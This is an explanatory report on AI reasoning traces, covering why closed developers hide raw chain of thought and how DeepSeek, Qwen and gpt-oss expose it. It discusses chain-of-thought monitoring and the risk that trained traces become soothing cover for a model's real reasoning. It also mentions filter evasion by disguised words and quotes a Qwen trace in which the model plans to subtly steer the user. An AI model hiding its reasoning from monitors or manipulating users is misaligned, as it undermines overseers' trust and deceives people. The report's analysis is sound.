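# Raw reasoning in open-weight models and the advice not to show it to users

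## Reasoning traces and why closed products hide them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes working text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it writes its answer. OpenAI brought such models to a wide public on 12 September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), compared o1 with the older GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and found that scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent on the trace.

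In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would not show users o1's raw traces, apart from a few samples it printed there. Anthropic and Google now treat the traces of their Claude and Gemini models in much the same way. But the Chinese company DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI itself have released other reasoning models whose full traces are visible to anyone who runs them.

### What a trace looks like

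Suppose a person asks a reasoning model how many days lie between 20 February and 5 March 2028. The trace might read: "February has 28 days, so 8 days after the 20th. Plus 5 in March, 13. Wait, 2028 divides by 4, so leap year, February has 29. 9 + 5 = 14." The model then answers, "There are 14 days between the two dates." The trace reads like someone's private notes and contains a wrong total that does not appear in the answer.

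The raw trace is the trace exactly as the model wrote it. A reasoning summary is a shorter text that a model writes from the raw trace and a product shows instead. For the question about dates, the summary might be "Counting the days and checking for a leap year", which leaves out the false start at 13.

Traces on hard problems run much longer than this one. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for a single reply. In a sample reply in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens belong to the trace.

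A model produces its reasoning trace and its answer in one continuous stream, so software has to tell them apart. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, stresses that traces "really are just text" which the model has learned to write before its answer. Developers reserve a few special tokens to separate the two. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of downloadable models, one marker opens a channel named "analysis" for the working text, and later markers close it and open a channel named "final" for the answer. DeepSeek's models use a simpler pair of tags, one at the start of the trace and one at its end. A program called a parser reads the stream as it arrives and splits the trace from the answer. Modular, whose software serves models to applications, puts the trace in a separate field of the reply. An application can then print, log or drop the trace with a few lines of code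 at most.

### Who holds the trace

Whether an application gets that choice depends on where the parser runs. A closed product is a model that people can reach only through its developer's own application or paid interface. When an airline builds a customer-service assistant on such an interface, the airline is the deployer (the company that runs a model inside an application), and the traveller who types a question is the end user. The model and the parser both run on the developer's servers, so the developer decides what to send out, and the airline may know no more about the trace than the traveller does.

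OpenAI's interface returns no raw reasoning tokens, and it returns a summary only to deployers who request one. In the guide's example, a question about the capital of France gets a one-sentence answer, and the summary is a short paragraph about keeping things brief while perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm. Google likewise sends Gemini's "thought summaries" only on request, and never the full thoughts. Anthropic's documentation for Claude, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw trace and that a different model writes the summary. Anthropic's newer models send no summary by default, and the company warns that several of them may refuse requests that try to get the internal reasoning into the answer. All three companies charge for every token of the full trace, even though customers can't see it.

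Developers of closed models do send out a version of the trace, but in a form that customers cannot read. A model that has called a tool or faces a follow-up question works better with its earlier reasoning at hand, and the developer's servers do not always keep a record of it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore give the deployer an encrypted copy to send back with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it to rebuild the original text. Google's "thought signatures" do a similar job.

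The developer of an open-weight model, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot use any of this machinery. A language model generates text one token at a time and computes each new token from all the text before it, so the computer that produces the answer must first produce the trace, unencrypted. Whoever controls that computer can therefore read the trace. The developer can advise against displaying it but cannot withhold it, because the output does not pass through the developer's server.

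Many deployers lack the hardware for large models, so they buy access from a host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers. The host has the raw trace and decides whether to pass it on. Some services advertise that they pass it on. OpenRouter gives deployers one interface to many model providers, and its documentation, *Reasoning Tokens*, describes reasoning tokens as "a transparent look into the reasoning steps taken by a model."

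### OpenAI's reasons in 2024

OpenAI explained its decision to hide o1's reasoning traces in two paragraphs near the end of the announcement, beginning with monitoring. If the trace is "faithful and legible", meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer and that a person can follow it, the developer can "read the mind" of the model and, for example, look for signs that it is manipulating the user. OpenAI wrote that this requires the model to have "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form", so the company could not train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users. Presumably the worry was that a model that loses reward for alarming traces may learn to write soothing ones.

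A trace without that training can contain things OpenAI would never allow in an answer, and the company did not want to show users "an unaligned chain of thought". It said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring".

There are four reasons, and OpenAI argued for only two of them. The clearest is the fear of what an untrained trace might contain. OpenAI (2025) described this more concretely a year later in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, giving the example of a model "reasoning about potential answers that might violate Model Spec policies". If someone asks for help with a crime, for instance, the model might draft part of the help while considering the request and then refuse, leaving harmful material in the trace but not in the answer. In the o1 announcement,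 OpenAI reported that o1-preview responded safely to 93.4% of its harder harmful prompts, against 71.4% for GPT-4o, but gave no figure for how often the traces themselves contained forbidden material.

Monitoring is only an indirect reason to hide reasoning traces. OpenAI can read o1's traces whether or not its customers can. According to OpenAI, monitoring requires leaving the traces untrained, and the company hides them because it will not show untrained text. A developer willing to show such text could monitor just as well. Hiding traces may also help monitoring in a way OpenAI did not spell out, because visible traces would attract complaints that would push the company towards training the traces to look better.

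The monitoring argument also seems to conflict with the announcement's safety section, where OpenAI reported good results from "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought". That sounds like the training that the company ruled out a few paragraphs later. The two may be compatible if OpenAI taught the model to reason about the rules and then did not penalise traces for their wording, but the announcement does not make this clear.

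OpenAI did not explain how hiding traces would improve user experience. Ronacher offers a plausible explanation from open-weight models, whose traces "can be long and confusing", and he thinks this is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see. It is a weaker reason to keep traces secret, because an application could hide them behind a button, and a deployer could use them for testing without showing them to end users.

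Competitive advantage was also left unexplained, but its meaning is easier to guess. A trace shows the steps a strong model took to solve a problem. A rival could train its own model on thousands of traces, which would give it much more to work with than the answers alone. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

OpenAI has not always given the same reasons since. The 2025 Model Spec mentions unaligned content and "competitive reasons", but its definition of the hidden chain of thought leaves out monitoring and user experience. OpenAI's developer guide *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives a two-word reason, "For safety", for showing the traces of the later models o3 and o4-mini only in summary. Anthropic writes that its summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse", but does not say there whose misuse or what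 kind. These are passing remarks in technical documents, so the omissions may mean little, but they make it hard for an outsider to tell how much weight each reason carries.

### A developer's objection

Simon Willison, a programmer who builds software on language models, was among the first to complain, on the day o1 was released. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) wrote, "interpretability and transparency are everything to me", and said that having key details of how the model handled his prompt hidden from him felt like "a big step backwards". He summarized OpenAI's motives as policy compliance and competitive advantage, and took the second to mean that OpenAI did not want other models trained on reasoning work it had paid for.

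His complaint was partly about money. OpenAI charged for reasoning tokens as output and suggested that developers set aside around 25,000 of them for suitable prompts, but its API did not return them, though people who used o1 in ChatGPT could read a summary of the steps. His larger complaint was that when a prompt produced a bad result, developers could not see where the model had gone wrong, such as by misreading an instruction or relying on the wrong document. In the example about the dates, a developer investigating an answer of 13 would need to see the line about February having 28 days.

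OpenAI had conceded in the announcement that its decision "has disadvantages". It said it tried to partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in the answer, and it pointed to the summary. This helps end users who want the good ideas, but it does less for Willison, who also needs the bad ones.

How well summaries can replace the full reasoning is debatable. Google tells developers to study Gemini's thought summaries when a reply disappoints them and to use what they learn to correct the model, so it believes summaries are good enough for some debugging. But on Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the displayed reasoning are more detailed than the rest, and Anthropic describes this detail as "particularly helpful for prompt engineering" (wording instructions to a model). This implies that the condensed version leaves out something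 developers can use.

Willison also predicted that other laboratories, including those that publish their models' weights, would start to replicate OpenAI's results. DeepSeek did so with DeepSeek-R1 and permits display of the model's trace, though at least one host advises caution. OpenAI later released gpt-oss, which comes with its full reasoning and with advice not to show it to end users. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that serve the model to follow OpenRouter's convention for returning the raw trace, since OpenAI's own "hosted models will not offer this feature for the time being".

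Open models that publish their traces weaken some of the reasons for hiding o1's trace more than others. A rival has less to gain from OpenAI's traces if it can download a comparable model and generate as many as it likes. But a dangerous passage in a ChatGPT trace still reaches the user who reads it, whatever DeepSeek has published. Open models do provide evidence about that risk, because anyone can run them and count how often such passages appear.

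## DeepSeek-R1: the developer permits display, a host advises caution

On 20 January 2025, about four months after OpenAI announced o1-preview, DeepSeek (2025) released its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The company published the weights (the trained parameters), the code and a technical report, and claimed that R1 performed on a par with o1. The evidence for that claim was DeepSeek's own. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's entry in a catalogue for deployers, reproduces DeepSeek's results table, in which R1 solves 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems and the December 2024 version of o1 solves 79.2%.

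### Licence and chat application

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people copy, change and sell a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek wrote in the release notice, "Distill & commercialize freely!" It added that customers could now use the outputs of its paid interface for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and distillation. The word "now" suggests its earlier terms were narrower.

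A developer can publish a model's parameters and still forbid others to train competing models on its output. DeepSeek permitted such training, both for the downloaded model and for the one on its own servers. Its Chinese press release, available in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, announced that users may train other models on R1's output and that the interface gives them the model's chain of thought.

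R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Meyer (2025) noted in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* that it is too large for a consumer laptop. DeepSeek therefore distilled it into six smaller models by training existing models from Qwen and from Llama, Meta's open-weight family, on R1's output. DeepSeek reported that the two largest matched o1-mini.

People could use R1 without downloading the model, through DeepSeek's website or phone app. Within a week, the app was the most downloaded in Apple's App Store. When users turned on DeepThink mode, R1's reasoning trace appeared on screen before the answer. ChatGPT users at the time saw only a summary of o1's reasoning steps.

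DeepSeek had also worked to make the text more readable. According to Microsoft's entry, an earlier version, R1-Zero, was trained only with reinforcement learning and reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and inconsistent in its language. For R1, DeepSeek added a small set of prepared examples and some fine-tuning to fix this, probably in part because it expected people to read what the model wrote.

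### The trace in DeepSeek's interface

Deployers can access R1 through DeepSeek's API as deepseek-reasoner. DeepSeek writes in the API guide that customers get access to the chain of thought so that they can "view, display, and distill it", and it attaches no warning to any of these uses. OpenAI's API allowed none of them for o1's raw trace. Developers who view the trace can see where a prompt went wrong, which Simon Willison missed being able to do with o1.

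DeepSeek's server returns the trace and the answer in separate text fields, reasoning_content and content. If a deployer streams the reply as the model writes it, the trace arrives first, and DeepSeek's sample program stores the two in separate variables. The limit on the length of a reply, 32,000 tokens by default and 64,000 at most, covers both the trace and the answer, so a long trace leaves less room for the answer.

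In the guide's example, a user asks whether 9.11 or 9.8 is greater and then asks how many Rs there are in "strawberry". A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the deployer must send the first question and answer again with the second question, but leave out the first trace. If the reasoning_content field is still there, the server rejects the request with error 400, the standard code for a malformed request. DeepSeek doesn't explain the rule, but old traces can be very long, and the savings in space and computing are probably enough to justify leaving them out.

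Because of this rule, a deployer could show the trace, log it or throw it away after each reply without making the next reply worse.

DeepSeek has since changed the rule. As of mid-2026, *Thinking Mode*, its guide to the V4 models, describes an interface that still returns the raw trace in reasoning_content and has reasoning on by default. The server ignores any old trace it receives unless the model has called a tool. After a tool call, the deployer must send the trace back in every later request, and leaving it out now causes the 400 error.

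In DeepSeek's example, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model reasons that it needs the date and calls a tool that returns 19 April 2026. It then works out that tomorrow is the 20th and calls a weather tool with that date. At each step, the sample program sends back the traces so far so that the model can continue its plan. When the user then asks about Guangzhou, the program still sends the Hangzhou traces.

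OpenAI and Anthropic meet the same need with encrypted copies that only their own servers can read, while DeepSeek lets the deployer carry the text unencrypted. Any company that builds a tool-using assistant on V4 therefore has to keep the raw traces for as long as the conversation lasts, even if it never shows them. A deployer that worries about what the traces contain has to consider its stored records as well as what users see.

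The V4 guide does not include the phrase "view, display, and distill" or any advice against display. Little can be inferred from the omission, because DeepSeek rewrote the page for new models and a new set of controls, and customers can still do all three things with the text they receive. Anyone who wants DeepSeek's explicit permission to display the trace has to consult the older guide.

### Microsoft's warning

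Because R1's weights are open, other companies could sell access to it within days of its release. Microsoft did so at the end of January 2025 through Azure AI Foundry, its service for deployers, and advised more caution than DeepSeek about showing the model's reasoning to users.

In the catalogue entry, Microsoft writes that it and outside researchers found R1 "less aligned than other models". It says R1 seems to have had less of the refinement that makes a model's behaviour safe and appropriate for users. R1 was therefore more likely to produce harmful content, and it scored lower on tests of safety and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. Microsoft warns that the trace "may contain more harmful content than the model's final response". It asks deployers to consider how their application will use or display the trace, and says they "may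 want to suppress the reasoning output in a production setting".

Microsoft's advice is mild. Microsoft returns the full trace to deployers and does not tell them to hide it, so developers can still read it while they build and test. A company could follow the advice fully and still have everything Willison had asked for.

Microsoft also does not say how often R1's traces are worse than its answers, or how much worse. Under the entry's heading for safety evaluations, it says the provider has supplied none. Microsoft runs prompts and replies through its own filters for harmful content by default, but it describes those filters right after the advice about traces, so it evidently does not expect them to catch everything.

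Microsoft's reason for caution resembles OpenAI's fear of showing "an unaligned chain of thought", but Microsoft blames a lack of safety work on one particular model. OpenAI's concern comes from leaving the trace untrained, so it would apply to any model the company trained this way. If Microsoft is right, a developer could produce traces fit for display by training the model better.

The catalogue entry gives only the date of its last update, December 2025, but the warning is much older. *Getting started with DeepSeek R1 at Azure AI Foundry*, a futurework.blog post written the day after its author heard of Microsoft's release, lists the company's recommendations for using R1. One is to pay attention to the reasoning when showing it to end users, because it might contain "more harmful" text. Microsoft had therefore given the advice by 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released the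 model.

DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025, and Microsoft's entry for it, *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, repeats the warning word for word. The new version scored higher on several tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where its score rose from 71.5% to 81.0%. The identical wording suggests that Microsoft copied the text from the old entry. Microsoft may have checked the new model's traces and found the same problem, but it does not say so.

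Microsoft had also retrained R1 itself, aiming for a model that would discuss subjects on which R1 held back and would be harder to misuse. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes further training on about 110,000 safety examples and about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics where people had reported bias in R1. Microsoft used the original R1 to write the traces and answers for these examples, which DeepSeek's licence clearly allows.

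The entry for this version does not repeat the warning about traces. Microsoft notes there that "previous limitations and considerations for the model remain", and it recommends filtering and monitoring in general terms. A careful deployer would probably assume the old warning still applies, but someone who read only this entry would not know about it. The entry was last updated in June 2025, half a year before the entries for the other two, so the omission may be an oversight.

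The warning includes no measurements, but in the same entry Microsoft reports scoring R1's traces and answers separately on 320 harmful requests. Overall, the traces were harmful slightly less often than the answers, but they were harmful more often on some subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons. The word "may" in the warning is therefore accurate, and a deployer has reason to test the traces on the kinds of requests its own users are likely to make.

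### Text that vanished from DeepSeek's application

DeepSeek's app showed R1's traces to millions of people without advising caution, and it soon displayed text that the company could not leave up. Chinese rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content the law forbids. Reporters who tried the app in its first weeks saw how DeepSeek handled such text.

Meyer, writing for Fortune, asked R1 about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, where Chinese troops killed hundreds or thousands of protesters in June 1989. The application began to display information about the massacre, then replaced it with an apology. Paragraphs about human rights violations against the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in western China, disappeared in the same way. CNN's McCarthy got a similar result two days later. *DeepSeek is giving the world a window into Chinese censorship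 and information* (McCarthy, 2025) describes an account of the 2019 Hong Kong protests that got as far as a "significant erosion of civil liberties" before the application erased it. When she asked about Tiananmen in Chinese, she got an immediate refusal.

*What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* (Li, 2025), published by the German broadcaster DW, compares DeepSeek's English and Chinese answers more fully. It reports that DeepSeek wrote English replies of 600 to 800 words on Taiwan, Tibet and the camps in Xinjiang, but that the application deleted several of them within about two seconds. In Chinese, DeepSeek mostly refused to answer or repeated official positions. Li advised people who use DeepSeek in English to save their answers quickly.

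None of the three reporters separates the trace from the answer, so their tests do not show whether the trace triggered the deletions. Ludditus' *Trying to understand the stupid Chinese AI censorship*, a post on a personal blog, describes a request made with DeepThink on, in which only the trace contained anything sensitive but the application still withdrew the reply. If this one blogger's reading of a single exchange is right, DeepSeek's filter covered the trace as well as the answer, and a user could lose an acceptable answer because of something in the trace.

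*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, gives the best account of how such deletions work. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested the chat services of DeepSeek, Baidu, ByteDance, Moonshot and Alibaba from 9 to 16 March 2025. Three experts on Chinese information controls helped them write 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for a total of 240. A program typed each one into each service five times, as a person would, while the researchers decrypted the traffic between the browser and the service to compare what the server sent with what the user saw.

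For DeepSeek, the study tested the older V3 model with web search on, not R1 with DeepThink, so it has no measurements of traces. It does explain how DeepSeek's service could block a question on arrival, after a web search, or while the answer was already under way. In the last case, the server sends the answer in pieces and a filter checks the text as it grows. When the filter finds something forbidden, the server ends the reply with a code for filtered content instead of the usual code for a finished reply, and the web page replaces the text with a refusal. By then the user's computer has often received almost the whole answer.

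DeepSeek blocked 88 of the 240 questions at least once. It blocked 230 times in all, and about 62% of those blocks came during the answer. Across all five services, only 29 of the 349 questions blocked this way were blocked on all five attempts, whereas blocks on the question itself were almost perfectly consistent. This makes sense because the question stays the same on every attempt, while the answer varies. For example, DeepSeek's filter stopped the reply to the harmless-looking question "Who is the leader of China?" because it contained Xi Jinping's name. The researchers also got past every filter by disguising words in their questions and asking the models to substitute or misspell others in their answers.

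A filter like this would have more to check in a reasoning trace, which comes before the answer, may be many times as long, and often contains facts that the answer leaves out. DeepSeek could have held back each reply until the filter had checked all of it, but users would then have waited a long time and lost the live trace that made the application attractive. Later tests suggest that DeepSeek continued to delete text it had already shown to users. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords*, based on hundreds of questions in traditional Chinese about labour rights, describes answers that the model began and then replaced mid-sentence.

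The filter belongs to DeepSeek's service and does not come with the weights. Meyer saw some sign of this when he ran one of the small distilled models on a laptop. It answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, and declined only to say whether Xi had done anything bad. But that model was a Llama or Qwen model trained on R1's output, and the full R1 answered less freely on Azure. When futurework.blog's author asked it there about Tiananmen Square, it declined with a stock sentence about being "an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". Ablove and colleagues recorded the same sentence 36 times from DeepSeek's own service, and attribute it to the model's training, not the filter. In Microsoft's test of about 3,300 questions on blocked topics in 11 languages, R1 gave an uncensored reply to 30.7%, and Microsoft's retrained version to 99.3%.

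So a second form of censorship stays with the model wherever it is hosted. When the blog's author told R1 on Azure to think about the Tiananmen question, the model wrote that it remembered "this is a sensitive topic, especially in China". A user who saw only the answer would have learned that R1 was being harmless, but the trace showed that the refusal was about Chinese politics. The author found this interesting as a developer but concluded that the trace can reveal more than a company might want in a live product.

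DeepSeek's deletions support one part of OpenAI's case. A developer that displays raw traces will sometimes show things it would never approve in an answer, and it may try to delete text the user has already read. But the deletions are poor evidence that readers are harmed, because the text DeepSeek deleted in these tests was mostly accurate information that the Chinese government does not want people to have.

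### OpenAI's fuller summaries for o3-mini

On 6 February 2025, seventeen days after the release of R1, OpenAI began showing users of o3-mini, its newest reasoning model, a more detailed version of the chain of thought. Until then, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning models had shown only a high-level overview.

TechTalks presents this in its title as an answer to DeepSeek. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised a much more helpful and detailed version of the reasoning soon and added, "credit to R1 for updating us". OpenAI also had a commercial reason to respond. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 and let customers read all of them, including the reasoning, while Ablove and colleagues put OpenAI's price for o1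 at $60.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, described the change in a post quoted in Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025). He wrote, "These aren't the raw CoTs", but thought the new version was a big step closer. He also recalled that in OpenAI's private briefings before the release of o1-preview, people usually understood that the model was a big deal when they saw the chain of thought live. This is awkward for OpenAI's 2024 claim that it hid the trace partly for user experience, since its own researchers had found the trace to be the most convincing thing to show.

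The company gave a clearer account of that reason this time. A representative told the technology site eWeek that the raw trace stays hidden "as it's hard to understand". eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* reports that OpenAI processes the text before users see it, simplifying explanations that are too complicated, removing "unsafe" reasoning and translating the result into the user's language. The removal step implies that OpenAI expected some of o3-mini's raw traces to contain unsafe passages, though the company again gave no figure. DeepSeek had addressed the complaint that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to understand by training its next model to write more readably. OpenAI had reason to avoid that approach if it wanted to leave the trace untouched for monitoring.

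Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, stated the commercial reason most plainly in a Reddit thread that eWeek quotes. "Showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation", he wrote. He added that people want to see it, "at least power users", so the company would look for the right way to handle both. His remark confirmed Willison's guess about what OpenAI had meant by "competitive advantage" in the o1 announcement.

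By the time he wrote, anyone could download R1 and distil it with the developer's permission. OpenAI could still protect only what o3-mini did better than R1, and a rewritten trace was a compromise way to do so. It gave power users more of the steps to check but kept from competitors the exact text the model had learned to write.

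## Qwen: reasoning that deployers can switch on and off

DeepSeek-R1 writes a trace before every reply, so a deployer that worries about the text can only hide it. Alibaba's Qwen models often let deployers stop the model from writing a trace. Many deployers have that option, because Qwen was the most downloaded open-weight family in the world as of November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

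Alibaba's first open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, did not let deployers switch its reasoning off. OpenRouter listed it on 28 November 2024, eleven weeks after OpenAI announced o1 and almost two months before DeepSeek released R1. In the model card, *QwQ-32B-Preview*, the Qwen team called it an experimental research model and warned that it might change languages without notice, or reason in circles and produce "lengthy responses without a conclusive answer". A finished version, QwQ-32B, followed in March 2025. Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking*, a guide for deployers last updated in December 2025, classes QwQ-32B as "thinking-only", meaning it always reasons before replying.

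### How the switch works

In April 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3, a set of eight open models ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Alibaba calls them "hybrid-thinking" models because each can either reason first or answer immediately.

The switch is a setting called enable_thinking in the chat template, a short script that turns a list of messages into the single text that the model continues. The setting is on by default in the open models. With it on, the model puts its trace between a pair of tags, as DeepSeek's models do, and then answers. *Qwen3 Best Practices*, a guide to ms-swift, a toolkit for training and running models, has an example in which someone asks Qwen3-8B "who are you?" The reply starts with the opening tag and the words "Okay, the user is asking". With the setting off, the template adds an empty pair of tags, so the model continues with the answer.

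Users can also control Qwen3's reasoning by typing commands. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, a copy of the Qwen3-8B model card, explains that adding /no_think to a message turns reasoning off and /think turns it back on. In a long conversation, the model follows the latest command. Cho (2025), a blogger who tried both controls, guesses that Alibaba trained the model on examples marked /think if they included reasoning traces and /no_think if they didn't.

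These commands work in the end user's messages as well as in the deployer's instructions. If an airline logs the traces of its customer-service assistant to check for trouble, a traveller could type /no_think and leave the airline with no trace to log. The airline would have to remove the command from incoming messages to prevent this.

A deployer that runs the model itself must also separate the trace from the answer. Qwen's documentation includes a sample program that labels everything before the last closing tag "thinking content" and everything after it "content". If the program finds no closing tag, it treats the whole output as the answer. That is correct when thinking is off, because the model then writes no closing tag. But the sample also stops each reply at 32,768 tokens, and a trace cut off by this limit has no closing tag either. An application that used this program and displayed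 only the "content" would then show the user a long, unfinished raw trace.

Many deployers leave the separation to vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models. *How to get thinking content in qwen3.5 thinking*, a thread on the vLLM forum, tells them to start the server with a parser made for Qwen3, which puts the trace in a field called "reasoning". Earlier versions of vLLM called the field "reasoning_content", so an application written for the old name may miss the trace.

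### Limits on length

Reasoning makes replies longer and slower. In one example in Alibaba Cloud's guide, the hosted Qwen-Plus model uses 360 tokens for its trace and answer to the 10-token question "Who are you". Qwen therefore lets users of its hosted service set a "thinking_budget", which caps the number of tokens in the trace. When a trace reaches the limit, the model stops reasoning and answers immediately. All of Alibaba's reasoning models from Qwen3 onwards support the setting, though not through every version of the interface.

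A short budget makes the trace less useful to a reader. If the limit is 500 tokens, the trace may break off before the model has checked its work or chosen between two answers, and the reader cannot see how the model got from there to its final answer.

Alibaba has changed how the switch works across releases. In July 2025 it updated the largest Qwen3 model as two separate models, one that always reasons and one that never does. In Qwen3.8, released in 2026, the 27-billion-parameter version has the enable_thinking setting. For the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, Qwen lists "non-thinking support" among the extra features of the hosted edition, Qwen3.8-Max, which implies that the downloadable model always writes a trace.

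### Traces from earlier turns

The Qwen3 model card advises deployers to leave old traces out of the conversation history, and the chat template removes them if a deployer leaves them in. DeepSeek's interface for R1 rejected requests that included old traces.

Both companies later changed their approach. According to AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.8 27B*, a copy of the model card, Qwen3.8 has a setting called preserve_thinking that keeps the reasoning from earlier messages. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 Highlights*, a host's copy of the card, shows the setting on by default. Alibaba's reason was probably the same as DeepSeek's, to help the model continue a plan after a tool call, but Alibaba lets the deployer turn the setting off. While the setting is on, the deployer has to store raw traces, as it would for a tool-using assistant built on DeepSeek's V4.

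### No advice on display

Alibaba gives no advice on whether to show traces to end users in the getting-started instructions of its *Deep thinking* guide, the sample code for Qwen3 or the limitations listed on the QwQ-32B-Preview card. By contrast, DeepSeek expressly allowed customers to display R1's traces, and Microsoft warned them to be careful.

Alibaba's sample programs in Python, Node.js and Java each print the full reasoning trace under a "Thinking Process" heading, followed by the answer. This is weak evidence of what Alibaba thinks a finished product should do, since sample programs are meant to show developers that the feature works. But a developer who copied the code into an application unchanged would be showing users the raw traces.

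One of the printed traces shows why a company might hesitate to show reasoning to users. Asked who it is, Qwen-Plus reasons that it can "subtly plant seeds in my answer to encourage further questions", then gives a friendly introduction that ends by asking how it can help. The answer would seem ordinary on its own, but a customer who read the trace might feel manipulated. The passage breaks no rule and would hardly harm anyone, so it has more to do with user experience than with safety. It is also what OpenAI hoped to find by monitoring traces, a sign that the model intends to steer the user.

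At least one host presents Qwen's visible reasoning as a selling point. In *Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking*, Google Cloud recommends the model for "tasks requiring transparent logic", such as mathematical proofs and difficult debugging. Yet Google never sends customers the full thoughts of its own Gemini models. It evidently accepts that raw reasoning is useful to customers, so its reasons for withholding Gemini's must either outweigh that usefulness or apply only to Gemini.

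### What the hosted models return

Alibaba also sells models whose weights it does not release, so it could hide their reasoning traces as OpenAI does. If Alibaba published traces only because open weights leave it no choice, it would probably hide them for these models.

The Chinese edition of Alibaba Cloud's guide *deep thinking* includes the January 2026 version of Qwen3-Max, which the company marketed as Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Alibaba returns this model's trace in the reasoning_content field. Qwen3.6-Plus, another hosted-only model, sends its trace through the same field while it writes. Alibaba also uses this field for its open models, and a comment in its sample code describes the contents as the "Full thinking process".

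This field appears to hold the raw reasoning, although the equivalent field in some closed products holds a summary. When asked "Who are you", the hosted Qwen-Plus begins its trace with "Okay, the user is asking", exactly as the downloaded Qwen3-8B does. The evidence is stronger for Qwen3.8-Max. *qwen3.8 max*, a documentation page from Cloudflare, which gives developers access to the model, includes a reply to a question about the three laws of thermodynamics. Its trace consists of clipped notes such as "Need answer succinctly but detailed. Need final." The usage record counts 99 reasoning tokens, which roughly matches the printed trace of about 70 words plus punctuation. A summary would normally be much shorter than the billed text.

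Hiding Qwen3.8-Max's trace would have protected little, because Alibaba built that model on one with open weights. Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.6-Plus are stronger evidence of Alibaba's willingness to show reasoning, since rivals could not download them but could still collect their traces. OpenAI's Kevin Weil had argued that showing the whole trace leads to competitive distillation. Alibaba either worried less about this or thought that customers' access to the trace was worth the risk. It may also have had less to lose, because it was trying to catch up with the American laboratories.

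As of December 2025, thinking was on by default in Qwen's open hybrid models and off by default in its hosted ones. A deployer that called Qwen-Plus without turning thinking on received no trace because the model had not written one. OpenAI's customers, by contrast, pay for a trace they do not receive.

Qwen4-Max, a hosted-only model that Alibaba released on 16 November 2026 with thinking on by default, may mark a change. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) reports that in multi-turn conversations the reasoning comes back with "an encrypted block" that the deployer must return unaltered. OpenAI and Anthropic use encrypted copies in this way because they withhold the raw text. Alibaba could be doing the same, or it could also be sending a readable trace and using encryption to stop deployers from editing the reasoning. TecAdmin does not mention which, and it is a site for system administrators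 reporting on Alibaba's documentation, so the evidence is thin. The encryption does show that Alibaba no longer relies only on deployers sending the reasoning back as plain text, as it did with the open Qwen3.8.

### The move to hosted-only flagships

In spring 2026, several Chinese developers offered new models only through their own servers. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* names Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni and Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo, and reports that Tencent and Baidu also sold their leading language models only as a service. According to the article, they did this because Chinese laboratories have far less investment than American ones and can't easily charge for a model that anyone can download.

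The move toward closed weights has not been steady. Alibaba's earlier Max models were already hosted-only, as TecAdmin notes, but in July 2026 the company promised open weights for Qwen3.8, its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggests that Alibaba partly wanted to disrupt the momentum of a rival, Moonshot. Alibaba published those weights, then kept Qwen4-Max closed four months later. In December 2026 another Chinese company, MiniMax, announced plans to release the weights of its new flagship, M4, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*.

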